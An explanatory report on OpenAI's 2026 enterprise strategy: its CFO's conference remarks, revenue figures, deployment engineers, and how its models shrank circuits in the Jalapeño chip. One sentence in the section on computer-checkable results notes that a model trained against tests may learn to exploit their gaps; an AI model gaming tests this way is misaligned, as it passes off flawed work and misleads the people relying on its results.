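# OpenAI's products for chip design, life sciences and finance, and its enterprise revenue growth in 2026

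## What did OpenAI's finance chief say at the Goldman Sachs conference?

In the second week of September 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke in San Francisco at the Communacopia + Technology Conference, where Goldman Sachs brings technology, media and telecoms executives together with its clients. She said that OpenAI was focusing on industries including chip design, life sciences and financial services, and that its revenue from business customers had grown 32% from June to July. The fullest public account of the talk is Hu's (2026) Reuters article, *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source*.

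Friar joined OpenAI in June 2024. According to TelecomTalk, she was previously chief executive of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, and finance chief of the payments company Square. Before that she spent years at Goldman Sachs, the conference's host, which says she was head of technology equity research.

### What OpenAI sells

Most people know OpenAI through ChatGPT, which they can use free with advertising or pay for monthly. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Annual Recurring Revenue Tripled to $20 Billion in 2025* lists the monthly US prices as of January 2026 as $8 for Go (the cheapest paid plan), $20 for Plus and $200 for Pro. Companies also buy ChatGPT, paying by the seat, which is one account for each employee who uses it.

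Developers instead pay by the token when they connect their own software to OpenAI's models through an application programming interface (API). Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes. Each is about three-quarters of an English word, so a 750-word document is roughly 1,000 tokens.

OpenAI also has Codex, an agent it built for programmers. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. A chatbot can give a programmer advice about a bug, but a coding agent can also open the files, change the code, run the tests and try again if they fail. Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, told Fortune (2026) that the company meant to use it to bring agents into other kinds of office work. By July, OpenAI was also selling businesses an agent called ChatGPT Work.

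Advertising is the newest line. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026.

The 32% figure refers to enterprise revenue, which is what OpenAI earns from organisations and developers rather than from individual ChatGPT users and advertising. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported more than one billion weekly users and more than two million business customers, twice as many businesses as a year before.

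### The claims

According to Hu, Friar made these points:

- OpenAI is focusing on sectors that include chip design, life sciences and financial services.
- It is experimenting with prices that depend on business outcomes, where until now customers have paid for use.
- It used its own models in developing Jalapeño, its custom chip, and got from the start of the project to tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory, within nine months.
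- It recently cut the price of Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80%, which helped to raise use of the model about tenfold.
- Luna can cost a customer less than a Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run) rented through a cloud provider. Friar's example was GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.
- Codex has 25 million users.
- Enterprise revenue rose 32% from June to July, while the annualised revenue of the whole company rose 20%.
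- Enterprise and consumer revenue were roughly equal by the middle of the year. OpenAI had aimed to get there by the end of it.

A Chinese financial site also relayed CNBC's account of Friar's remarks. 杨's *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%* gives the same two growth rates and adds that Friar called the enterprise business very strong and said the consumer business was also growing at a good pace. Both accounts took the growth rates from Friar, so their agreement supports the reporting of what she said, but the figures are still the company's own.

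Hu's figure of 25 million Codex users is among the least precise of the claims because it has no stated period. It could count people who use Codex weekly, people who use it monthly, or everyone who has ever opened it. Fortune reported more than 1.6 million weekly active users in early March, and Denise Dresser, then OpenAI's chief revenue officer, wrote of 3 million that spring. Readers can't calculate a growth rate from 3 million to 25 million until OpenAI says what the larger figure counts.

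The claim about the balance between enterprise and consumer revenue is easier to check, because OpenAI has described that split several times. Briefly's *Top OpenAI exec dishes at a Goldman Sachs conference* reports that an OpenAI executive put it at 70% consumer and 30% enterprise in 2025. Friar has said that the company entered 2026 at 60% consumer and 40% enterprise. In the spring, Dresser wrote in *The next phase of enterprise AI* that enterprise made up more than 40% of revenue and that she expected parity by the end of the year. Rough equality by mid-year fits that trend and means that enterprise sales ran ahead of the plan. However, these figures are all shares of revenue, and enterprise's share can rise either because enterprise sales speed up or because consumer sales slow down.

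### What a run rate is

The 20% in Friar's remarks is growth in annualised revenue, or run rate, which is the revenue of a short period, usually a month, scaled up to a full year. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) reported in mid-August that OpenAI's run rate had passed $40 billion, or about $3.3 billion a month.

A run rate measures the current pace of sales, so a fast-growing company's run rate at the end of a year is well above its actual revenue for that year. The executive whom Briefly quoted expected OpenAI's total revenue for 2025 to be about $13 billion, but its run rate at the end of that year was around $20 billion, about 50% higher.

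Reports often blur annual revenue and annualised run rate. ITPro's *OpenAI CFO teases new money-making plans* states that OpenAI's revenue "topped $20 billion in 2025", but the figures it then quotes from Friar's blog post are labelled ARR, which ITPro spells out as annualised run rate. Other outlets expand ARR to annual recurring revenue. Strictly, that would cover only income that renews by contract or subscription, so metered API use may not qualify.

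### How a private company's figures get out

OpenAI is private and does not publish quarterly accounts, as companies listed on an American stock exchange must. In June 2026 it filed confidentially for a listing, sending draft documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, for a review that the public cannot see. In August Friar forecast to staff that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026). By 4 December it had no listing planned for the time being, according to 中财网's *OpenAI CFO直言：信任与变现成投资者最大关切* (2026).

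Until a prospectus appears, outsiders depend on what executives choose to say and what other people pass on. OpenAI declined to disclose revenue numbers for Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026), even though the article was based on an interview with Friar. More has come out of closed meetings. CNBC obtained part of the transcript of a staff meeting in late July, and someone who attended a shareholder meeting on 14 August described it to the press.

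The 32% figure first surfaced at that shareholder meeting, more than three weeks before the Goldman Sachs talk. The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT* reported that July revenue had risen 20% on the month "with business customers up 32%". That phrase could mean either the number of customers or the money they spent. At the conference, which was open to the press, Friar tied the figure to enterprise revenue. OpenAI also told shareholders that enterprise revenue had overtaken consumer revenue, which is consistent with the two being roughly equal at mid-year and enterprise growing faster over the following month. Shareholders also heard that advertising was approaching a run rate of $1 billion, which is about 2.5% of a $40 billion total.

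The Next Web described the $40 billion run rate as roughly double that of a year earlier, whereas PYMNTS called it roughly double that of the end of 2025. If Friar's figures are right, only PYMNTS's comparison can be correct, because the run rate reached $20 billion at the end of 2025 after a year of steep growth and so must have been lower in August 2025.

Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported a claim from the July staff meeting that OpenAI's annualised recurring revenue that month "had already exceeded the total for the second quarter". Taken literally, this means little, because almost any business's annualised revenue exceeds its sales for a single quarter. Friar probably meant that OpenAI had added more annualised revenue in July than in the whole second quarter, but the published wording is unclear.

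### The date and the record

Friar almost certainly spoke on Tuesday 8 September. In a story dated that day, Hu wrote that Friar spoke on "Monday", but that Monday was Labor Day, a US public holiday, and the conference had not begun. Goldman Sachs's programme runs from Tuesday 8 to Friday 11 September, with sessions from about 7:30 am. The photograph that Reuters sent out with the story has a time stamp equivalent to 5:43 pm on Tuesday in San Francisco. "Monday" looks like a mistake that other outlets copied.

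No transcript or recording of the September talk appears to be public. Goldman Sachs published one of Friar's interview at its technology summit in London in March 2025, so one may still appear for this talk. The only full sentence now available in her own words compares Luna with GLM 5.3 and ends "on a cloud layer, we are cheaper". Everything else is paraphrase, so particular verbs, including "focusing", may not be the ones she used.

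赵's *OpenAI CFO：当AI让一切“经验”贬值，什么才是企业的稀缺品？* is a long Chinese-language transcript of Friar from the same week, and it is easy to confuse with the missing Goldman Sachs transcript. It records a podcast interview of 10 September with the consultant Declan Kelly and contains nothing from the conference.

### What others read into the talk

The Reuters headline overstates the story by describing OpenAI as offering AI for chip design, when the story describes the company only as focusing on the sector. Hu also writes that the industry push reflects competition from Anthropic and from Chinese open-weight models. That may well be correct, but Hu does not attribute it to Friar.

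Retellings went further than the headline. 财闻's *OpenAI提供AI芯片设计服务，CFO称其成本优势优于开源方案* (2026), for example, claimed that OpenAI provides chip-design services. It also dropped the word "enterprise" from the 32% revenue growth figure, making that figure appear to contradict the 20% growth it reported in overall annualised revenue over the same weeks.

Park (2026), in *OpenAI Used Its Own AI Models to Design the Jalapeno Chip*, reads a grand strategy into the same few remarks. Park claims that OpenAI is becoming a "full-stack utility" and that owning the chip "directly supports" the 32% growth in enterprise revenue. But the chip cannot have helped July's sales, because it was not yet in use. Park's own article reports that Broadcom, which developed Jalapeño with OpenAI, expects small prototypes in late 2026 and production at scale only in the first half of 2028.

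Without these additions, little remains of the part of the talk about industries. Friar doesn't name a product for chip designers, drug companies or banks in either news account, nor does she give a customer in any of the three industries, a price, or the share of revenue they bring in. The story about Jalapeño is about OpenAI using its own models on its own chip, which a company can do without selling a design tool to anyone else.

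Friar had also publicly mentioned two of the three industries before. In January, PYMNTS reported, she wrote that AI was moving into "scientific research, drug discovery, energy systems and financial modeling", and that pricing by outcome would follow. She had added chip design to the list by September, by which time OpenAI had a chip of its own.

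## Why would a maker of general-purpose AI build products for particular industries?

OpenAI's general models already write code, read contracts and answer questions about proteins, so it isn't obvious why the company would sell something separate to a chip designer, a drug company or a bank. An industry-specific product is a model, or a package of model, tools, data and support, that a company builds for the work of one industry. The commercial case for building one goes roughly like this:

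1. General models are getting cheaper and easier to swap for one another, so a good model alone won't keep a customer.
2. Customers want returns they can measure, and returns are easier to measure on a particular job.
3. Expert work in some industries costs so much that a tool which speeds it up can command a high price.
4. A computer can check the results of some of that work, which lets a developer train the model further.

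OpenAI's executives have made parts of this argument in public. Each part has some evidence behind it and a weakness.

### Models that customers can swap

Customers have plenty of alternatives to OpenAI's models. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Google's Neon model has been gaining share on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in the same week as the article. One early tester of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. Prices are also falling, at least for cheaper models such as Luna.

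This evidence shows that customers can switch, not that the models are equally good. The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2 for OpenAI's stalled revenue in the autumn. If buyers thought all the leading models were the same, a disappointing one would have cost OpenAI very little revenue. OpenRouter's users are unusual because they have chosen a service that makes switching easy. A bank that has spent a year connecting a model to its internal systems will switch more slowly.

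So a maker of general models could reasonably draw the opposite conclusion and spend its money on making the next general model better.

### Returns that customers can measure

Hu's report of the Goldman Sachs talk linked the industry push to customers' demand for a return on their AI spending. Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* (2026) reports that finance chiefs mostly cannot tell what they are getting for their money. One executive oversaw accidental spending of half a billion dollars on Anthropic's Claude in a single month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said cost was the second most common difficulty customers raised with him, after putting AI to work in their organisations.

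The value of an AI tool is easier to measure when the tool does a narrow job. A chip company can count the hours its engineers spend checking a design before and after they get the tool, whereas the value of giving every employee a chatbot is hard to measure. OpenAI's job advert *Technical Deployment Lead, Semiconductors* asks for someone who will set a baseline, measure results before and after deployment, and report the return to the customer's executives. OpenAI would therefore be measuring the value of its own product. Axios points out that OpenAI has an incentive to talk about outcomes rather than prices, because its models are among the most expensive.

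Customers may not want industry products. Dresser wrote in April that companies were "tired of AI point solutions that don't talk to each other" and wanted one system for the whole business. A tool that only helps with chip layout or credit risk is a point solution. OpenAI can partly solve this problem by building such tools on a common platform, but much of what it sells would then be the platform.

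### Expensive expertise

OpenAI's job adverts also give a rough idea of what expert work costs. OpenAI's *Physical Design Engineer, Forward Deployed Engineering* offers $162,000 to $302,000 a year, plus shares, for someone who has taken complex chips through to tape-out. At the midpoint of that range, a tool that saved an engineer a tenth of their working time would free about $23,000 worth of time a year. A year of ChatGPT Pro cost $2,400 at January's prices. OpenAI may pay more than most chip companies, but even at half the salary it would have a lot of room to charge more for such a tool.

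A customer won't pay more than the product saves it, though, and competition can push the price far below that. If Anthropic's or Google's model saves the same tenth of a year, the chip company can use one seller's offer to negotiate a lower price from another.

OpenAI could keep more of the value by taking a share of what customers produce with its technology. Friar suggested at Davos in January that OpenAI might take a licence to a drug that a customer discovered this way, The Information reported. Altman raised the idea of royalties in February but said that OpenAI had no such partnerships at the time, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). In *Why OpenAI’s drug royalties proposal won’t work*, Albergotti (2026) predicted that biotech companies would not agree to royalties.

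### Results that a computer can check

Developers can improve a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This requires a way to score the attempts, and in chip design a simulator can do it. For example, if the model writes the RTL (the code that describes what a circuit does) for a circuit that multiplies numbers, the simulator feeds the circuit thousands of pairs of numbers and compares each output with the right answer. No engineer has to mark the work, so the developer can repeat the process an enormous number of times.

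The three industries differ a lot in how much of the work software can check quickly. In chip design, a simulation can take minutes, but a full check of the layout takes much longer, and the final test is a working chip. In drug discovery, software can compare some predictions with known laboratory results, but learning whether a drug helps patients takes years of trials. In finance, a program can check that a spreadsheet balances, but not whether a new loan was a good idea, because the borrower has not yet repaid it or defaulted.

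Passing tests also doesn't prove that an answer is correct. A circuit can pass every test its engineers wrote and still fail on an input nobody tried, and a model trained against those tests may have learned to exploit their gaps. The advantage may not last either, because a rival can buy a simulator and train its own model the same way.

### How to specialise a model

The simplest method is to connect the unmodified model to the customer's data and software. When an employee asks a question, a search program finds the relevant records that the employee has permission to see and adds them to the model's prompt. To take an action, the model writes a structured request, such as a database query, and the surrounding software runs it and returns the result.

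OpenAI's Frontier is a platform for companies that run AI agents. According to OpenAI, one layer connects agents to data warehouses, customer records and internal apps, another runs the agents, and another evaluates their work. Each agent has its own identity, so the customer can limit what it can access. The platform also accepts agents from other suppliers.

A developer can go further and train the model on expert tasks. Specialists write example problems with good answers, and training adjusts the model's parameters to bring its answers closer to the specialists'. Where many answers would be acceptable, the specialists write a rubric instead. The model makes several attempts, a grader scores them against the rubric, and training reinforces the better ones. Training on expert tasks can teach judgement that is hard to put into a prompt. But it takes a lot of specialists' time, which is expensive,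 and it can make the model worse at other things. The developer also usually has to repeat it when a new base model comes out.

Operating an industry's tools takes separate training. A model with access to a layout program can send it commands, but may not be able to predict which command will speed up a slow circuit. To train the model, the developer puts the program inside a training environment, where the model issues commands, reads the error logs and tries again. The developer can score the finished layout on its power use, speed and area.

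Finally, the seller can send its own engineers to work inside the customer's business. The industry calls them forward deployed engineers, and Fore (2026), in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley*, traces the practice to the data company Palantir. In the announcement of its deployment business, OpenAI (2026) set out the usual steps:

- The engineers first look for the places where AI could create the most value.
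- They choose a few workflows together with the customer's managers.
- They then design, build, test and launch a system that connects OpenAI's models to the customer's data, tools and controls.

OpenAI says openly that it connects its models to customers' systems and sends engineers. Its Frontier page and deployment announcement don't mention retraining a model for a customer, but its chip-design job adverts come closer to describing this. The duties they list include writing "golden tasks" (test problems with agreed answers), rubrics and acceptance criteria, and passing on what staff learn to OpenAI's researchers to help shape "model behavior". This material could be used for training, but the adverts present it as a way to evaluate systems. OpenAI also has a chip-design product, GPT-Synopsys, that carries the name of a maker of design tools.

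### Who does this work at OpenAI

OpenAI has two groups of deployment engineers. The older is its in-house Forward Deployed Engineering team, which has specialists in semiconductors and the life sciences. OpenAI's job posting *Manager, Forward Deployed Engineer (FDE), Life Sciences* lists the life sciences group's customers as drug and biotech companies, research institutions and the contractors that run studies for them.

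The newer one is the OpenAI Deployment Company, which OpenAI launched on 11 May 2026 with more than $4 billion of initial investment. OpenAI holds a majority stake and controls the company. The private equity firm TPG leads a group of 19 outside investors and partners, including Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey. OpenAI says these firms sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, which gives the new company many potential customers.

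The Deployment Company got its first 150 or so engineers and specialists by agreeing to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm. In July it agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, which took the total into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). It was still choosing its first customers that month, according to 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*, which cites a Wall Street Journal article. By November, OpenAI's Frontier page offered the company's engineers to Frontier customers.

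Consulting firms help with sales and installation. In April Dresser named McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group, Accenture and Capgemini as "Frontier Alliances" partners. OpenAI has since put $150 million into the broader OpenAI Partner Network. Haranas (2026), in *5 Big OpenAI Partner Executive Hires From AWS And Google Cloud*, found the network still expanding in November under managers OpenAI had hired from the two cloud companies. Dresser is no longer revenue chief. Brockman told her in August that her time at the company was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*.

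Embedding engineers with customers is a slow and costly way to sell software. Colin Jarvis, who runs the in-house programme, said that a team usually has one to five engineers and stays for months or years. Fore puts pay for the job at more than $188,000, so a team of five costs more than $940,000 a year before travel and overheads. OpenAI hopes to reuse what it builds for one customer with the next, and its semiconductor advert lists such reuse as a measure of success. If each customer needs something different, OpenAI will earn the margins of a consulting firm on this work.

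The method is not unique to OpenAI either. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers* (Liang, 2026) describes all three companies hiring for the same role.

### What if the next general model is better?

The most serious argument against industry products is that the next general model may make them obsolete. In 2023, for example, the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model it had trained on a mixture of financial and general text. Later that year, researchers at Queen's University in Canada and at JPMorgan tested GPT-4, a general model from OpenAI, on financial tasks for which Bloomberg had published BloombergGPT's scores. Although Bloomberg had better financial data, GPT-4 was a much stronger model to begin with and did better on most of the tasks.

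A new base model can eliminate the benefit of months of extra training, but it doesn't eliminate a product's connections to a customer's databases, the permissions, the test problems or the redesigned workflow. A better model may make all of these more useful. OpenAI makes this argument for its Deployment Company, whose systems it says are "designed to improve as new models, tools, and deployment patterns come online".

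A team at the Spanish bank BBVA had worked for months on an AI tool for analysing credit risk when an OpenAI engineer showed them a different design, in which some agents review the output of others. Accuracy then rose from under 60% to 80%. BBVA credits the new design and doesn't mention a special banking model, which is a small piece of evidence that the bank had been getting much less out of general models than they could deliver. Arnaud Fournier, the Deployment Company's technology chief, said that the gap between what models can do and how people use them had never been so large. Friar had made closing this gap OpenAI's priority for 2026, "especially in health, science, and enterprise", in a January post quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI’s 2026 focus on practical AI points to enterprise*.

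The BBVA result needs some caution because it covers one tool at one bank, and the published account does not explain how accuracy was measured. Praise from BBVA or Goldman Sachs is also not independent evidence, since both banks are founding partners of the Deployment Company. Dresser named Goldman Sachs as a customer too, and the bank hosted Friar's talk.

OpenAI is better placed than a start-up to survive a leap in general models, since it may well be the company that makes the leap. A rival's model is a greater threat. A customer could use the test problems it wrote with OpenAI's engineers to try out a rival's model in an afternoon, and switching would be easier still because Frontier is open to other suppliers' agents. Customers would still be reluctant to rebuild a system that works, which would help OpenAI keep them, but less than having the best model would.

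### The December memo

On 3 December 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff in a memo that "time-discounted revenue" would be the company's north star. He wrote that they should consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it, and should stop chasing "proxy metrics" such as weekly users. Most projects should aim for results in about six months, because "two years is an eternity in AI". Constantin (2026) summarises the memo from Bloomberg's report in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*.

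Time-discounting means treating a dollar as worth less the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $100 that arrives in two years is worth about $83 today, and $100 that arrives in ten years is worth about $39. At 50% a year, the same sums are worth about $44 and less than $2. The published accounts of the memo don't give a rate, but the remark that two years is an eternity suggests a high one.

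Brockman made an exception for long-term bets, and gave AI drug development as an example. It would need the exception because a new drug commonly takes ten years or more to get from discovery to sale, so a royalty on it would be worth almost nothing if future revenue were steeply discounted. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*, also quotes Brockman calling frontier reasoning models "the most important foundation of two-year revenue", which puts the general model ahead of anything OpenAI builds on top of it.

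Constantin's and Faisal's accounts don't mention chip design or financial services, so we can only infer what the memo means for those industries. Neely (2026), in *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)*, quotes Brockman as saying that OpenAI will "sometimes build for people and companies who can pay" before it can offer a new capability to everyone. This favours products for banks and chip companies, which can pay. The six-month horizon suits these industries less well, because embedded teams can stay with a customer for years. It favours work that brings in fees early, such as a paid pilot, over training a specialised model that might earn its cost back in 2028.

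OpenAI's life sciences work probably falls into two categories. Some of it can earn fees now, such as the regulatory paperwork for drug approvals, for which one customer described on OpenAI's Frontier page uses agents. Discovering drugs for a share of the profits falls under the exception, which protects it only while OpenAI is willing to wait for those profits.

OpenAI publicly emphasized other parts of its business that week. When Forlini asked about the reported stall in revenue, the company said that advertising was "scaling rapidly" and that enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter. Forlini's article describes OpenAI's Daybreak cybersecurity products as another major focus and doesn't mention chip design, life sciences or financial services. One short reply is weak evidence of a change in strategy, but The Information had also reported that Brockman was pushing the company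 toward cybersecurity, and under the memo's rule every industry team now has to compete with advertising and Daybreak on how soon it can bring in money.

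## How have OpenAI's models been used to design chips?

OpenAI's models have redesigned circuits in OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, and in processors from AMD, which competes with Nvidia in the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most AI. OpenAI has also tested five of its models on two small public processor designs. Its main technical account of this work is *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, a post of 18 November 2026 in which OpenAI calls the changes to Jalapeño "expert-level design improvements". In most of the work, a model rewrote the code for a working circuit to make the circuit smaller, faster or less power-hungry.

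### From specification to tape-out

A large AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, so nobody draws it by hand. Engineers describe the chip in code, and software turns the code into a physical layout. The work has six stages, though teams go back and forth between them:

1. Architects write a specification, which sets out what the chip must do, how fast it must be and how much power it may draw.
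2. Engineers write the RTL, usually in a language called SystemVerilog. It describes the chip's registers, which hold data between ticks of the clock, and the logic that the data passes through on its way from one register to the next.
3. Verification engineers check the RTL against the specification. They simulate it on many test inputs, and they use formal tools, which prove mathematically that certain errors cannot happen.
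4. Synthesis software converts the RTL into a network of standard cells (small ready-made circuits from the factory's library) and estimates the area and speed of the result.
5. Layout software places the cells on the chip and runs wires between them. Engineers then check the timing again, because long wires slow signals down, and repeat the check for different temperatures, voltages and variations in manufacturing.
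6. The team sends the finished layout to the factory, which is the tape-out.

Mistakes take more time and money to fix at each stage. An engineer can fix an error in the RTL in an afternoon, but an error in a finished chip can require new masks (the stencils that the factory prints from) and months of delay.

The most obvious uses for a language model are in the second and third stages, where engineers mainly write code, write tests and read error logs. It can also write quick simulations for the architects. Synthesis and layout already have powerful optimising software, so in those stages the model runs the software and interprets its reports.

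Synthesis software works within the structure the engineer wrote, which is why a language model could find savings that the software had missed, according to 郑 (2026) in *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*. The software can simplify the logic between two registers, but it has little freedom to move the registers or change the number of adders if the RTL fixes them. A language model can change both by rewriting the RTL.

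### A multiplier, step by step

For example, a circuit might multiply two 8-bit binary numbers the way students do long multiplication, with one row for each digit of one number. It then has eight rows to add up, which takes seven additions.

Suppose an engineer's RTL adds the rows one after another, and each addition takes 0.2 nanoseconds. All seven additions take 1.4 nanoseconds, which is longer than the chip's one-nanosecond clock cycle. The engineer therefore spreads them over two cycles, with a few dozen bits of registers in between to hold the running total and the rows not yet added.

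A model can improve this circuit in a loop:

1. The model regroups the additions so that they run in parallel. The circuit adds the eight rows in four pairs, then adds the four results in two pairs, then adds the last two. There are still seven additions, but they take three rounds, or 0.6 nanoseconds. The whole multiplication now fits into one cycle, so the model deletes the registers in the middle.
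2. An equivalence checker compares the new circuit with the old one. If any input gives a different answer, the model gets that input back as a counterexample and tries again.
3. Synthesis software reports the area, speed and power of the new circuit.
4. The model reads the report and proposes another version. The loop ends when the versions stop improving or the budget runs out.

The second step gets harder as the inputs get larger. A simulator can try all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit inputs, but there are about 18 billion billion pairs of 32-bit inputs, and trying them all would take nearly 600 years at a billion a second. A formal equivalence checker avoids this by feeding both circuits the same symbolic inputs and searching for any case in which their outputs differ. If it proves there is none, the circuits match on every input. Sometimes the search is too large to finish, and the engineer still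 doesn't know whether the new circuit is right.

The new multiplier also delivers its answer a cycle early, so a neighbouring circuit that still collects the answer on the second cycle may pick up the wrong number. 郑 describes a subtler problem that arises when the next circuit is busy and signals the multiplier to wait. The registers in the middle hold the unfinished work during the wait, and without them a new pair of inputs can overwrite a result before it is collected. Tests that never pause the circuit would not reveal this error. The checker therefore has to compare how the two versions behave over many cycles, including pauses and resets, and match up states that they store in different places.

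Floating-point numbers, the kind AI chips mostly use, add another difficulty because the order of additions can change the answer. In 32-bit floating point, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. Doing the subtraction first and then adding 1 gives 1. A model that regroups additions in a floating-point circuit has to preserve the rounding or show that the difference is acceptable.

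A correct, smaller circuit can still lose its advantage at the layout stage. For example, if a model saves area by making two parts of the chip share one adder, the layout software has to run longer wires to the adder and add switches to choose between the two sources. The wires and switches can use up the area saved or slow the circuit down.

### What the models changed in Jalapeño

Jalapeño is a chip for inference, which means running trained models. Its matrix unit multiplies large grids of numbers, which is most of the arithmetic in a language model, and its vector unit does the remaining calculations on lists of numbers. Both units contain many copies of the same small circuits, so a saving in one adder or multiplier repeats across the chip.

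OpenAI began using its models on these circuits in early 2025. In the vector unit they worked on floating-point adders and multipliers, number conversion and special functions, and in the matrix unit on low-precision dot products (sums of many small multiplications). The models tried different logic for the same calculation, moved work from one clock cycle to another, let several operations share hardware and cut the amount of data stored between steps. Two Chinese accounts of the November post, by 郑 and in 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑* (2026), give the same results:

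| Part of Jalapeño | Change in standard-cell area | Change in delay |
|---|---|---|
| One multiplier | about 15% smaller | from two clock cycles to one |
| One adder | about 15% smaller | none (two cycles) |
| Whole vector unit | about 13% smaller (estimate) | not given |
| Whole matrix unit | about 10% smaller (estimate) | not given |

Like the example above, the multiplier became both smaller and one cycle faster. But OpenAI hasn't published the before and after circuits, as 郑 points out, so outsiders can't tell how the model improved it.

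An earlier article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), gives a lower figure for the vector unit. It reported in August that OpenAI claimed an 8% reduction in that unit's area and a 10% reduction in the matrix unit's. OpenAI's own August post gives no area figures. The best figure to use is 13%, because it comes from OpenAI's later, more technical account, which specifies that the standard cells shrank. The 8% may refer to the area of the whole unit, including memory that the models didn't change. The two figures would agree if standard cells took up about 60% of the vector unit, but this is a guess, and OpenAI may have revised its estimate.

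These figures apply only to parts of the chip, and much of the chip is memory and connections. If the standard cells of the two units covered 40% of the chip, the changes would have freed 4% to 5% of it. Brockman spoke of "massive area reductions" on a podcast in 2025, according to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*. A 15% saving on a circuit that engineers had already optimised is large by industry standards, but "massive" suggests a much larger one.

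It is also unclear which model did the work. 凤凰网 names GPT-4o and 郑 names o3-mini, while OpenAI mentioned only "earlier generations" in its August post. The dates slightly favour o3-mini, which OpenAI released at the end of January 2025, but GPT-4o was already available by then. The difference has some technical interest, because o3-mini was trained to reason at length before it answers and GPT-4o was not. Either way, the model was far weaker than the ones OpenAI sells now. Shan and colleagues mention GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models that helped to design the chip, but OpenAI released that model after the first version of Jalapeño had gone to the factory, so it could only have helped with later work, such as revisions and software.

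凤凰网 reports that OpenAI confirmed the improvements in tests of the manufactured chips. A working chip is good evidence that the redesigned circuits function at full speed, but it can't show that they are 13% smaller than the old ones. That comparison comes from the design files, and OpenAI had no reason to manufacture the old version.

Some outside evidence suggests that Jalapeño's arithmetic is correct. Shan and colleagues visited OpenAI's laboratory and found that language models running on Jalapeño scored about as well on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as they did on Nvidia's chips. A badly wrong multiplier would have ruined those scores, but a rare error in the last digit might not have shown up, since language models tolerate small inaccuracies.

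### Did AI get the chip to tape-out in nine months?

Friar reportedly counted the nine months from the start of the project. In its June announcement, OpenAI (2026) made a narrower claim, counting nine months "from initial design to manufacturing tape-out", and said it believed this was the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip of its kind. The announcement also includes the phrase "from design to production in nine months", which is wrong because volume production had not started by then.

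Shan and colleagues start counting earlier. They date the beginning of design work to the middle of 2024 and put the time from first hiring to tape-out at about 16 months. Their dates, together with OpenAI's, give this timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team and designing the chip |
| About February 2025 | The nine months begin, counting back from tape-out |
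| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| About May 2026 | Testing of the first chips begins |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes the first results, with a revised version already at the factory |
| End of 2026 | OpenAI plans to start using the chip in its data centres |
| 2027 | Production increases gradually, mostly late in the year |

Both counts can be right if "initial design" means the start of detailed circuit work and the seven months before that were spent on hiring and planning. OpenAI's posts don't define the term. The nine-month figure therefore fairly describes one phase, but not the whole project, which Friar's version implies it covers. The last date in the table is also uncertain, because Broadcom forecasts production at scale only in 2028.

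Sixteen months is still fast (Shan and colleagues call it "extremely fast"), and the chip performed well. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems on three open-weight models. SemiAnalysis watched the tests in person but took the numbers from OpenAI. It thought Nvidia's newer Rubin chips were the fairer comparison, and found Jalapeño ahead of the published Rubin results on work per unit of power and about level on cost.

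Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reports that OpenAI cut typical development times in half. Even if that is right, AI was only one of the things OpenAI did differently, so the figure doesn't show how much of the speedup came from AI.

Broadcom's help was another factor. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed expertise in connectivity and other areas. OpenAI's June announcement also credits Broadcom with the silicon implementation, which broadly means turning the design into something a factory can make. A first-time chip company would normally need years to build that skill. Shan and colleagues add that OpenAI spent a lot of money, had an excellent team and made pragmatic design choices. It also started from scratch, with no older software for the chip to support.

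The most useful evidence of how much AI contributed comes from Brockman. On the 2025 podcast, he described giving the model components that people had already optimised and letting it "just pour compute into it". He estimated that human designers would have needed about another month to make the same improvements, which might have extended the work from nine months to ten.

OpenAI probably wouldn't have waited, because a team with a deadline can tape out with slightly larger circuits. In that case, the models saved area rather than time. The August post supports this for the arithmetic circuits, crediting AI with "allowing the team to fit more compute performance into the chip on schedule".

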